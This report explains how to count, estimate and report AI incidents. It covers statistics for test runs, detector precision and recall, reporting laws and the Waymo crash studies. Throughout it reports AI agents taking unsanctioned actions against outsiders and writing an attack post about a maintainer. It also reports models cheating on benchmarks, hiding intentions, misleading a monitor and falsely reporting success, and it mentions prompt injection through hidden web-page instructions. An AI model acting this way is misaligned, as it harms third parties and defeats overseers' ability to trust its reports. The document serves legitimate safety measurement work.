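The fourth row uses the rise in screened posts as a measure of reporting, which means that use must have almost tripled. That seems quite possible, since agents were spreading quickly among programmers at the time. In the last row, agents became twice as safe while the number of recorded incidents increased nearly fivefold. The study offers no way to choose among the rows, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect a greater tendency to scheme, wider deployment, heavier use or changes in reporting. Someone who quotes the "4.9x increase"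 as a measure of how AI behaviour has changed is assuming the first row.

### A count with a known denominator

A test of 122 runs by the AI Security Institute (AISI), in which some agents targeted real people, avoids most of these problems. AISI knew exactly how many runs there were and reviewed them all, using automated scans and experts, so it should have recorded nearly all the failures. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 runs, or 8.2 per cent. The remaining uncertainty comes partly from chance, since another 122 runs would probably have produced a different number.

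A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The 95 per cent Wilson interval includes every true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. The standard error is the typical size of chance variation, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n runs. For 10 bad runs in 122, the interval is 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. If the true rate were 4.5 per cent, we would expect 5 or 6 bad runs, and 10 is about the most that chance would plausibly produce. If it were 14.4 per cent, we would expect 17 or 18, and 10 is about the fewest.

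| Models | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5 to 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4 to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5 to 14.5% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0 to 8.0% |

The overall figure of 8.2 per cent is an average that depends on how often AISI ran each model, so it doesn't describe any single model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, we would expect about 26 bad runs. If it had left Mythos 5 out, there would have been one bad run in 79. A headline saying that "AI agents" attack outsiders 8 per cent of the time would reflect AISI's choice of models as much as the agents' behaviour.

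For the five models with no bad runs, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the misbehaviour rate. If a model misbehaves at a rate p, the chance that it behaves well n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. With 44 clean runs, the limit is 3/44, or 6.8 per cent. The Wilson limit is slightly higher, at 8.0 per cent, because it allows for a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end of the range, while the rule of three allows for 5 per cent at one end.

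A clean record in 44 runs is consistent with misbehaviour in 1 run out of 15. The record also combines five models, with an average of fewer than nine runs each. Nine clean runs by a single model would be consistent with a true rate of up to 28 per cent. A tester would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring that upper limit below 1 in 1,000.

### When one run affects the next

All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but AISI's were not. Later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, and several runs had the same misconfigured prompt. Nine bad runs with a shared origin provide less information than nine unrelated ones.

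Suppose, for illustration, that the 43 runs of Mythos 5 gave only as much information as 14 independent runs, three of them bad. The share of bad runs would still be about 21 per cent, but the interval would widen from 11–35 per cent to 8–48 per cent. The evidence that Mythos 5 differs from the five models with no bad runs would weaken more. If all six models had the same underlying rate, the chance that nine independent bad runs would all come from Mythos 5 is about 1 in 900, but with only three bad runs it rises to about 1 in 9. The case against Mythos 5 therefore depends more on the later reruns and simulations than on these counts.

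Reuse can also shift the estimate itself. An agent that finds a fake account ready for use may take a step it would never have taken alone, so the share of bad runs may be higher than among isolated agents. But many agents outside a laboratory will also come across things other agents have left behind. Which rate matters depends on how people will use the agents, and widening the interval does not help to choose between the rates.

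### What unreported cases could hide

Even when nobody knows how many failures went unreported, one can calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks in a year, and staff check 700 of them and find 20 incidents. The true rate is 2 per cent if all 300 unchecked tasks went well and 32 per cent if they all went wrong. The next year, staff check 800 of 1,000 tasks and find 30 incidents, so the range is 3 to 23 per cent. Recorded incidents have risen by half, but the true rate could have risen from 2 to 23 per cent or fallen from 32 to 3 per cent.

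Few people would take the worst case seriously, and an assumption can narrow the range. If unchecked tasks go wrong at most three times as often as checked ones, the true rate is between 2.0 and 4.6 per cent in the first year and between 3.0 and 5.3 per cent in the second. These ranges are much more useful, but they still overlap, so the company cannot tell whether its agents got worse. They also depend on the assumption, which would be a poor one if staff mostly checked the easy tasks.

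By the same reasoning, the count from X can establish little about a trend. If users had posted good evidence of half of all incidents in October 2025, the share recorded could at most have doubled, and changes in use and misbehaviour would have to account for at least a 2.45-fold rise. If they had posted evidence of 1 incident in 1,000, an increase to 5 in 1,000 would account for the whole rise. The true share is probably much closer to 1 in 1,000 than to half, because most people who see an agent misbehave do not post about it on X, and many work under confidentiality rules.

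AISI's test is much less vulnerable to this problem. If its reviewers had missed a quarter of the bad runs, the true number would be about 13 instead of 10, and the share would rise from 8 to 11 per cent, which is well within the range that chance alone could produce.

### What biased databases are good for

Even a biased record can prove that something happens, because one authentic case is enough. Before the study of X, the evidence that agents deceive people or get round restrictions came mainly from experiments. Screenshots are easy to fake, so the best cases are also supported by other evidence. In the only incident to score 8, a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an agent's proposed change, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. The maintainer gave his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which contained no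 request for such an attack.

The absence of a behaviour from the record is much weaker evidence than its presence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test, but ordinary users don't run such tests, so they would have had little chance to see this happen.

If a database contains few duplicates or false reports, its count also provides a minimum for the true number of incidents. That can be enough for a decision. A company that learns an agent has deleted six users' files has reason to add a confirmation step before it knows the rate. But a minimum may be almost useless as an estimate of the total. Mengesha and colleagues found only a few individual cases of self-harm, compared with an estimated 4 million bad responses, although most of those responses would not have led to any recorded injury.

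The details of individual cases can suggest where to intervene. In one incident that Jiao and colleagues examined, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so an age check or a warning aimed at its users' own safety could not have protected them. This is true however common such cases are. Jiao and colleagues also report which harms and causes appear most often in their collection, and rightly describe these as patterns in public reporting.

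Selective reporting can distort the shares in a database as much as the totals. Suppose 100 children are harmed by fake images and 100 by bad advice from an AI tutor, and newspapers report half of the first group but only 5 per cent of the second. The database then has 50 cases involving fake images and 5 involving bad advice, so fake images appear to make up 91 per cent of the problem. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks the shares of 14 themes over time and presents them as shares of media coverage. The figures are sound when read that way, and useful for learning which risks the public is hearing about.

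Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same cancels out when one period is compared with another. A database that always misses 95 per cent of cases will still show when cases double. This holds only if the bias is stable, and for AI agents in 2025 and 2026 it probably was not. New users, new products and new posting habits arrived in the same months as the incidents. Comparisons over time are safer for an established product whose users and reporting rules have hardly changed.

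## How can a representative record of AI failures be built?

A constant bias does little to distort comparisons over time, but nobody can tell whether a bias has stayed constant without at least one nearly complete count. People have tried four main ways to get such a count.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | Events above a legal threshold | Events below it, and events the company never noticed | Government sets the rules, the company writes the report |
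| Confidential voluntary reports | Near misses and mistakes, with the reporter's explanation | Whatever people decide not to report | A body that ideally cannot punish anyone |
| Review of logs | Events that nobody noticed or reported | Harm outside the logs, and cases the search overlooks | The company that holds the logs |
| Standard repeated tests | Failures in a known number of runs | Situations the testers did not think of | The testers |

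Logs and tests come with a measure of exposure. Reports usually don't, so someone has to find the miles or conversations elsewhere.

### What the law makes companies report

In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a person supervises. The order covers crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must report a crash even if its software handed control back to the driver a second earlier.

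The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, have much higher thresholds.

| Rule | Events covered | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order, as amended in 2025 | Crashes that, for example, kill someone, send someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or set off an airbag; for driverless systems, also lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage | 5 days; monthly for the lesser crashes | In force since 2021 |
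| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | Original start date August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on |
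| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |

Article 73 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, so it usually does not cover an ordinary chatbot. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

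SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of the intrusions during security tests in the summer of 2026, because they injured nobody and the agent that lied to a software maintainer was deceiving a stranger, not its developer. With such a high threshold, the law may produce no reports in most years. That is reasonable for a law meant to give early warning of catastrophes, but its reports will reveal almost nothing about how often agents damage files or mislead people. California also keeps the individual reports out of public records and will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

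The US federal government has moved towards requiring AI companies to report incidents but has not yet built a system for it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a presidential order of June 2026 did not compel AI companies to share information about their latest models. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites, officials said that companies must now notify affected parties and deal with such incidents, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the published accounts do not specify how the government will monitor compliance or what penalties it may impose.

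Even a low threshold and a firm deadline don't guarantee a good record. NHTSA warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for the number of cars or the miles they drive, and that companies differ in how they learn of crashes. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after every impact will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, and may look more dangerous. Companies can also omit the most important fact, as Cruise did when its first reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting.

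### Reports without punishment

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when they could descend. They told their company, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached the airline whose plane later crashed.

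The FAA set up a national scheme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, therefore took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

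The system is good for finding out what goes wrong and why, because reporters can explain what they saw and what they misunderstood. But NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports. For example, it receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. These might be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction, so the count is useful only as a minimum.

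Voluntary reporting can still be nearly complete. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the total. Reporters also have little to fear, since few people would blame a pilot for a wildlife collision. An altitude error is much more embarrassing, so the same approach might capture far fewer of them.

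Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems try both to learn from failures and to punish those responsible. The two purposes call for opposite designs. People are less likely to volunteer their own mistakes, which a learning system depends on, if they could be fined. A system for accountability has to identify who was responsible, and often needs a way for victims to report without the company's cooperation. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a separate system for each purpose, and perhaps several for different groups. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as flight attendants, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

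Lawsuits may do more than regulators to deter AI companies from recording harms. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a claimant's lawyer would want an honest internal account of how a product hurt someone. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits were pending. Many companies prefer to collect complaints and bug reports, which contain much of the same information without calling it "harm".

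McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but it would not give outsiders a better record. Under American law, claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a damages suit, although they can still gather the facts independently. A similar rule for AI incident reports would encourage candour, but it would put people at some disadvantage if their only evidence of what happened is in the company's files.

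McGregor wants governments to start with security incidents, for which they already have reporting channels and wide political support. This is practical, but the resulting database would contain hacked chatbots and few cases of bad medical advice. Anyone who later used it to rank the risks of AI would have to account for its focus on security. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a much wider range of incidents and create a path to federal reporting.

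### Searching the logs

Unlike aviation regulators, AI developers can search a written record of almost everything their systems did. Anthropic's investigations in 2026 show that this kind of search is powerful but can easily miss something. In July, Anthropic took only about a day to find three intrusions among its 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could reach at first had noticed nothing, so no reporting law or hotline would have uncovered those two cases.

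The review missed a fourth incident because the AI agent that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked the ones that contained it. Staff found the incident in August while gathering files for METR. Even a perfect detector would have missed it in the review, because those transcripts were never searched. A report on any log search should therefore state which records were searched and how the searchers know that no relevant records were left out.

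Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included every transcript from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with many other tests, training runs and logs of agents working for other agents. Anthropic does not describe them as customers' conversations, so the search can't show how Claude behaves with the public. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

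Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. The severity threshold matters too. In October, after a wider review, Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and other lesser incidents. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the review began with tests that were supposed to be offline and expanded to tests on live websites, internal use and training.

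Logs can also be missing where they are most needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that switched off safety filters for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also stopped the system from recording which of about 133 million exchanges the filters would have flagged. Anyone counting flags for that period would have found none and could have mistaken their absence for good behaviour.

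### From flagged cases to an estimate

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and its recall is the share of real failures that it flags. If both are known, the number of real failures is:

real failures = flagged cases × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks and a detector flags 2,000 of them. Reviewers read a random 200 of the flagged transcripts and find 60 real failures, so the detector's precision is 30 per cent and the flagged group contains about 600 failures.

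To estimate recall, they also read a random 5,000 of the 998,000 transcripts that the detector didn't flag, and find two failures. At that rate, the whole unflagged group contains about 400. This brings the estimated total to about 1,000 failures, or 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the detector's recall to about 60 per cent. A company would have announced 60 failures if it reported only its confirmed cases, and 2,000 if it reported every flag.

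Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, where reviewers found two failures in 5,000 tasks. That result is consistent with about 50 to 1,440 failures among all the unflagged tasks, so the total could be roughly 650 to 2,040 even if the figure of 600 for flagged tasks is exact. If the reviewers had found no failures in the sample, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 600 among the unflagged tasks. Reviewers can narrow the range by reading more transcripts of tasks where missed failures are likely, such as those that a second, more sensitive detector flags, as long as they keep sampling some of the rest at random.

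Some testers plant known failures in the logs and count how many the detector catches. This takes less work, but planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. A detector's misses are also not random, so it may miss the worst cases even if its average recall is good. The most worrying of Anthropic's transcripts, for example, was the one that led a monitor to treat everything as simulated.

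Precision matters just as much when someone presents a count as a minimum. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports tests in which an automated monitor flagged cheating in 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs (14.1 per cent) and in 7.8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's. The institute called these results lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cheating, but they are minimums only if false alarms are rare. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of cases and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be nearly 18 per cent. If a fifth of its flags were also false, the true rate would be 14.1 per cent, the same as the reported figure.

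Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for checking a detector. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives. Having two people read the same sample independently at least shows how often they disagree. Reading is also slow. At five minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take one person more than ten working weeks, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of model activity.

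### Standard tests

A standard test gives every model the same tasks, so it can measure differences between models far better than user reports. The AI safety company Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results on 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 scenarios. The lowest figure must come from repeated runs, because a single cheat in 25 runs would be 4 per cent.

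The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a similar test called CheatBench. Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time on it, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, and the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39 per cent of the time. Any OpenAI model on that list must therefore have cheated at least 39 per cent of the time, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have used different model versions. They also used different scenarios, and neither set is a random sample of what people ask agents to do.

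An invented example shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. Two models attempt ordinary tasks and impossible ones, which tempt them to cheat.

| | Cheating on impossible tasks | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Test with half of each | Use with 1% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 0.5% | 20.3% | 0.9% |
| Model B | 10% | 2% | 6.0% | 2.1% |

Model A looks more than three times as bad in the test but cheats less than half as often in use. Converting test results into a rate in use requires knowing how often each kind of task occurs, which only the companies' logs can record. Without that information, Gray Swan's figures are good evidence of how these models compare on these 25 scenarios. A gap as wide as 0.8 to 62.8 per cent probably reflects a real difference in how readily the models cheat, but a gap of a few percentage points may disappear with a new set of scenarios.

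Gray Swan says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model to malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, with a rate of 94.3 per cent. An OpenAI model came first for honesty, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. That connection is a good reason for someone else to repeat the honesty test, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Public tests also become less reliable over time, since developers can train on similar scenarios and models may learn to recognise them.

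### How robotaxi studies match like with like

The most developed comparison between an AI system and the people it replaces covers the robotaxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared crash rates on Waymo's driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same areas.

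They first had to count crashes the same way on both sides. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, so 100 such collisions in 100 million miles mean 200 crashed vehicles, a rate of 2 per million miles rather than 1. Counting collisions instead of crashed vehicles would have made human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

The researchers then matched the roads by leaving out motorways and adjusting the human crash figures for where Waymo's cars drive. For example, if people crash 2 times per million miles in the suburbs and 6 times downtown, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs, they average 3 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi company that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 5. A fleet with a rate of 3 would then have a crash rate 40 per cent lower than human drivers, although the unadjusted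 averages are equal.

Without corrections for severity and underreporting, Waymo's crash rate would look too high relative to that of human drivers. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, whereas two drivers with a dented bumper often exchange numbers and leave. NHTSA estimates that police never receive reports of about 60 per cent of crashes that damage only property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Kusano and colleagues therefore focused on crashes that caused injuries or deployed airbags, and raised the human injury rate to account for the missing 32 per cent. They did not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

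The correction for injuries is open to dispute, but removing it would not eliminate a large difference. If Waymo's injury rate is 80 per cent below the corrected human rate, it is still about 71 per cent below the uncorrected rate.

The study found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. The interval, from 39 to 99 per cent, is wide because such crashes are rare. There were also 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

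A separate comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) covers 25.3 million miles, over which Waymo had two claims for bodily injury and human drivers would have had about 26. Insurance claims have biases too, since they depend partly on who was at fault. But these biases differ from those of police reports, so the agreement between the two studies is stronger evidence than either alone.

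Critics object that Waymo employees took part in both studies. The crash reports are public, so outsiders can check the counts, but the mileage comes from the company. The studies also provide little evidence about deaths, which is a more serious limitation. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, and researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has repeatedly warned against treating fewer injuries as proof of fewer deaths. The lower rate of serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but one rare kind of fatal error could change the result.

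People also dispute which human drivers are the right comparison. The average covers drunk and exhausted people in old cars. Di Lillo and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with recent car models, and Waymo's injury claims were still 90 per cent lower. Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace typical trips, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a particular crash was excusable.

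Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Comparing crash rates would not have revealed this, but a school district in Austin noticed it in footage from its buses' cameras.

### What chatbots and agents still lack

| Step in the Waymo studies | Nearest equivalent for chatbots and agents |
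|---|---|
| Miles driven | No agreed unit; companies count users, messages or tasks |
| Same roads | No public breakdown of tasks by difficulty or risk |
| Airbags and injuries as measures of severity | No trigger that works for all products; a deleted file may be worthless or irreplaceable |
| Compulsory report of every crash | Only the most serious events, and only for some systems |
| Police and insurance records of human drivers | Almost no records of how often human assistants make the same mistakes |

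The human error rate on comparable tasks may be the hardest figure to obtain. Regulators could require companies to publish the number of agent tasks by type, but no authority has counted how often office workers delete the wrong folder. For many agents, it will be more practical to compare each version with the previous one on a similar mix of tasks.

Logs could supply much of the rest, but they contain people's medical worries and employers' secrets. A company can limit the intrusion by having software search all the logs and letting people read only a small random sample with names removed. Independent reviewers could then check the sample and the method while the data stays with the company. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly provides for this kind of review. It gives METR at least eight weeks of access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allows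 staff to share confidential information. But the agreement is voluntary and covers only a few incidents at one company.

A large company does not need a bigger sample than a small one. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen agent tasks and find no serious failure, the true rate of serious failure is probably below 3 in 10,000, whether the agents carried out a million tasks or a billion. A large developer could afford this review, but it might ruin a start-up, so a fair rule might exempt products with few users. Compulsory reports remain the better way to find the rarest disasters, because a sample of 10,000 would be far too small to detect them.

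Companies that voluntarily search for AI failures and publish them get bad press for it. Anthropic searched its logs, published what it found and got months of headlines about rogue agents, while a developer that hadn't searched would have had nothing to disclose. If every large developer had to review the same number of randomly chosen tasks and publish the result, a developer would no longer look worse than others just because it had searched.

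## How should an AI incident be presented and weighed?

Even with good data on how often AI systems fail, people will hear about most failures one at a time, often through a headline. They need to know whether an incident happened as told before they ask what it proves. Two of the most repeated stories about AI going wrong, one about tanks and one about a drone, probably describe events that never happened.

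### The tanks and the weather

In the usual version of the story, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks hidden among trees. It sorted the test photographs perfectly but failed on a new set. Someone noticed that the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

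Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected more than twenty tellings of the story, which differ in almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, while in others the clue was the time of day or how the film was developed. The tanks may be American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the researchers may discover their mistake within hours or in front of officers. No version leads back to a first-hand source. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus left the word out when he retold it in a book that year. jefftk, in *Detecting Tanks*, found an image collection that looked like the origin, then ruled it out because the story had appeared in print earlier.

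The story most likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking in the early 1960s. After a talk about a network that detected tanks, he asked whether it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had checked. Researchers at Philco-Ford were working on detecting tanks in aerial photographs around that time, and their method removed differences in overall brightness, so it should have avoided the problem. They could not publish their results because the Army classified their final reports. Gwern thinks that Fredkin attended their talk and that people later repeated his question as fact, which is plausible but unproven.

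A similar story, about a network that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, does have a source. The network's makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice, and a later writer retold the demonstration as an accident.

The AI Incident Database's *Report 422* is a copy of Gwern's article, filed under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". A count of the database's entries therefore includes a story that is probably a legend. The danger it illustrates is real, since researchers have found an image classifier that identified horses by a copyright mark on the photographs. Teachers warning students about such errors can use that case instead.

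### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack. In Hamilton's account, when the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for that, so it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, published his account, including the words "We were training it in simulation".

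Readers had reasons to doubt the story before anyone denied it. Hamilton had not given a date or named the system. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* also asked how a drone that needed permission to attack could have attacked without it.

On 2 June the society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which he said the Air Force had never run. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), an Air Force spokeswoman also denied that any such simulation had taken place, and suggested that his remarks were taken out of context. The suggestion about context is weak, because the printed quotation plainly describes a test. The War Zone pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure simulation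 at Hamilton's base. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force had run, so it concluded only that there was no evidence for the event as originally described, which is the right conclusion when the only source for a story withdraws it.

This thought experiment is still useful because it offers a testable explanation of why a system that earns points for a task might act against a person who interrupts it. Researchers examined that explanation in the 2025 shutdown tests, using real models and recording the runs. The results were less dramatic than the thought experiment and harder to interpret.

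### What a good report contains

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives rules that should keep both stories out of the database. An entry needs a specific event and at least one source that clearly supports the event's date, system, mechanism and harm. Thought experiments do not normally qualify.

The database records allegations without ruling on them, so its editors have to match their wording to the evidence. They write "allegedly" about a claim in a pending lawsuit. Once a company admits an event, they state the event directly but stay cautious about its cause. If a court or regulator has found a violation, they state that directly too, but they keep the "allegedly" after a settlement without an admission. They leave out speculation about motives. They prefer to cite an official document or a company's own disclosure, combined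 where possible with independent reporting, because a company knows what it did but may play down its responsibility. They try to avoid untraceable screenshots.

The guide counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, a rule that suits a database better than a safety argument. It is a near miss when a bank clerk stops a transfer to a fraudster, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count. Someone who wants to know how safe the robot is should count both kinds of event, because the danger has arisen each time a safeguard operates.

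Public sources rarely include what a model received or did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators also need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They sort causes into three groups:

| Type of cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| System | Training data, standing instructions, the code that connects the model to its tools |
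| Context | A vague request, a tool that is unavailable, a web page with hidden malicious instructions |
| Cognitive error | A mistake in observing, understanding, deciding or acting |

Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a customer's address to a stranger. The page is part of the context, the missing filter is a fault in the system, and treating the page's text as an order is a misunderstanding by the agent. All three descriptions can be true at once, and each suggests a different repair.

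Readers can misinterpret a model's logs without documentation of how it was trained. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for writing about cheating, which taught it to hide its intentions. Other causes of an incident don't appear in any single conversation. When a 2025 update made a version of ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause it, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

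Developers cannot publish everything, because logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in a report from what developers should keep for investigators who ask. Developers and outsiders may disagree about what to publish. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained to Anthropic on 2 September that it had not released the logs of its July incidents or told him how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) came with a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for outsiders to study. The transcript helps them check Anthropic's explanation of that incident, but Casar would need a count to learn how often such incidents occurred.

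Accident investigators report facts separately from causes. The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash gives the factual information first, then the analysis, then the probable cause. A reader who disagrees with the board about the employee's distraction can still use its record of what the radar detected. The separation also makes corrections easier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a view it later retreated from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. Anthropic's disclosures about the models' actions were still useful after its explanation changed.

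### A sensational summary, rewritten

The following summary describes an invented incident: "A rogue AI wiped out a food bank's donor list this week, then lied to cover its tracks. No charity is safe." A careful reporter might write this instead:

"On 3 March an AI agent deleted 1,140 of a food bank's 9,600 donor records while merging duplicates, then wrongly reported success. Staff restored all but 18. The cause is not yet known."

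The short version is hardly longer than the original, and the details can follow it.

| Part of the report | Details |
|---|---|
| System | Names and versions of the model and the agent program, with their standing instructions |
| Task and tools | Staff asked the agent to "merge duplicates and tidy up". It could delete records without asking anyone |
| Evidence | The full transcript, the log of commands and the database's own log. The developer has not commented |
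| Exposure | 31 earlier runs of the same task. Staff have checked six and found no wrongful deletions |
| Possible explanations | The agent mistook relatives at one address for duplicates, or the merge command deleted the old records and then failed |
| Unknown | Whether an error message reached the model |
| Correction, 9 March | An earlier version stated that the food bank had lost every deleted record. The reporter had not asked about backups |

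Whether "lied" is the right word depends on the unknown in the table. If the connecting code failed to pass on the error message, the agent reported success because it had no sign of failure. If the agent did receive the message, the false report is much more worrying. Staff could rerun the task on a copy of the database, with and without the message, to see which explanation fits.

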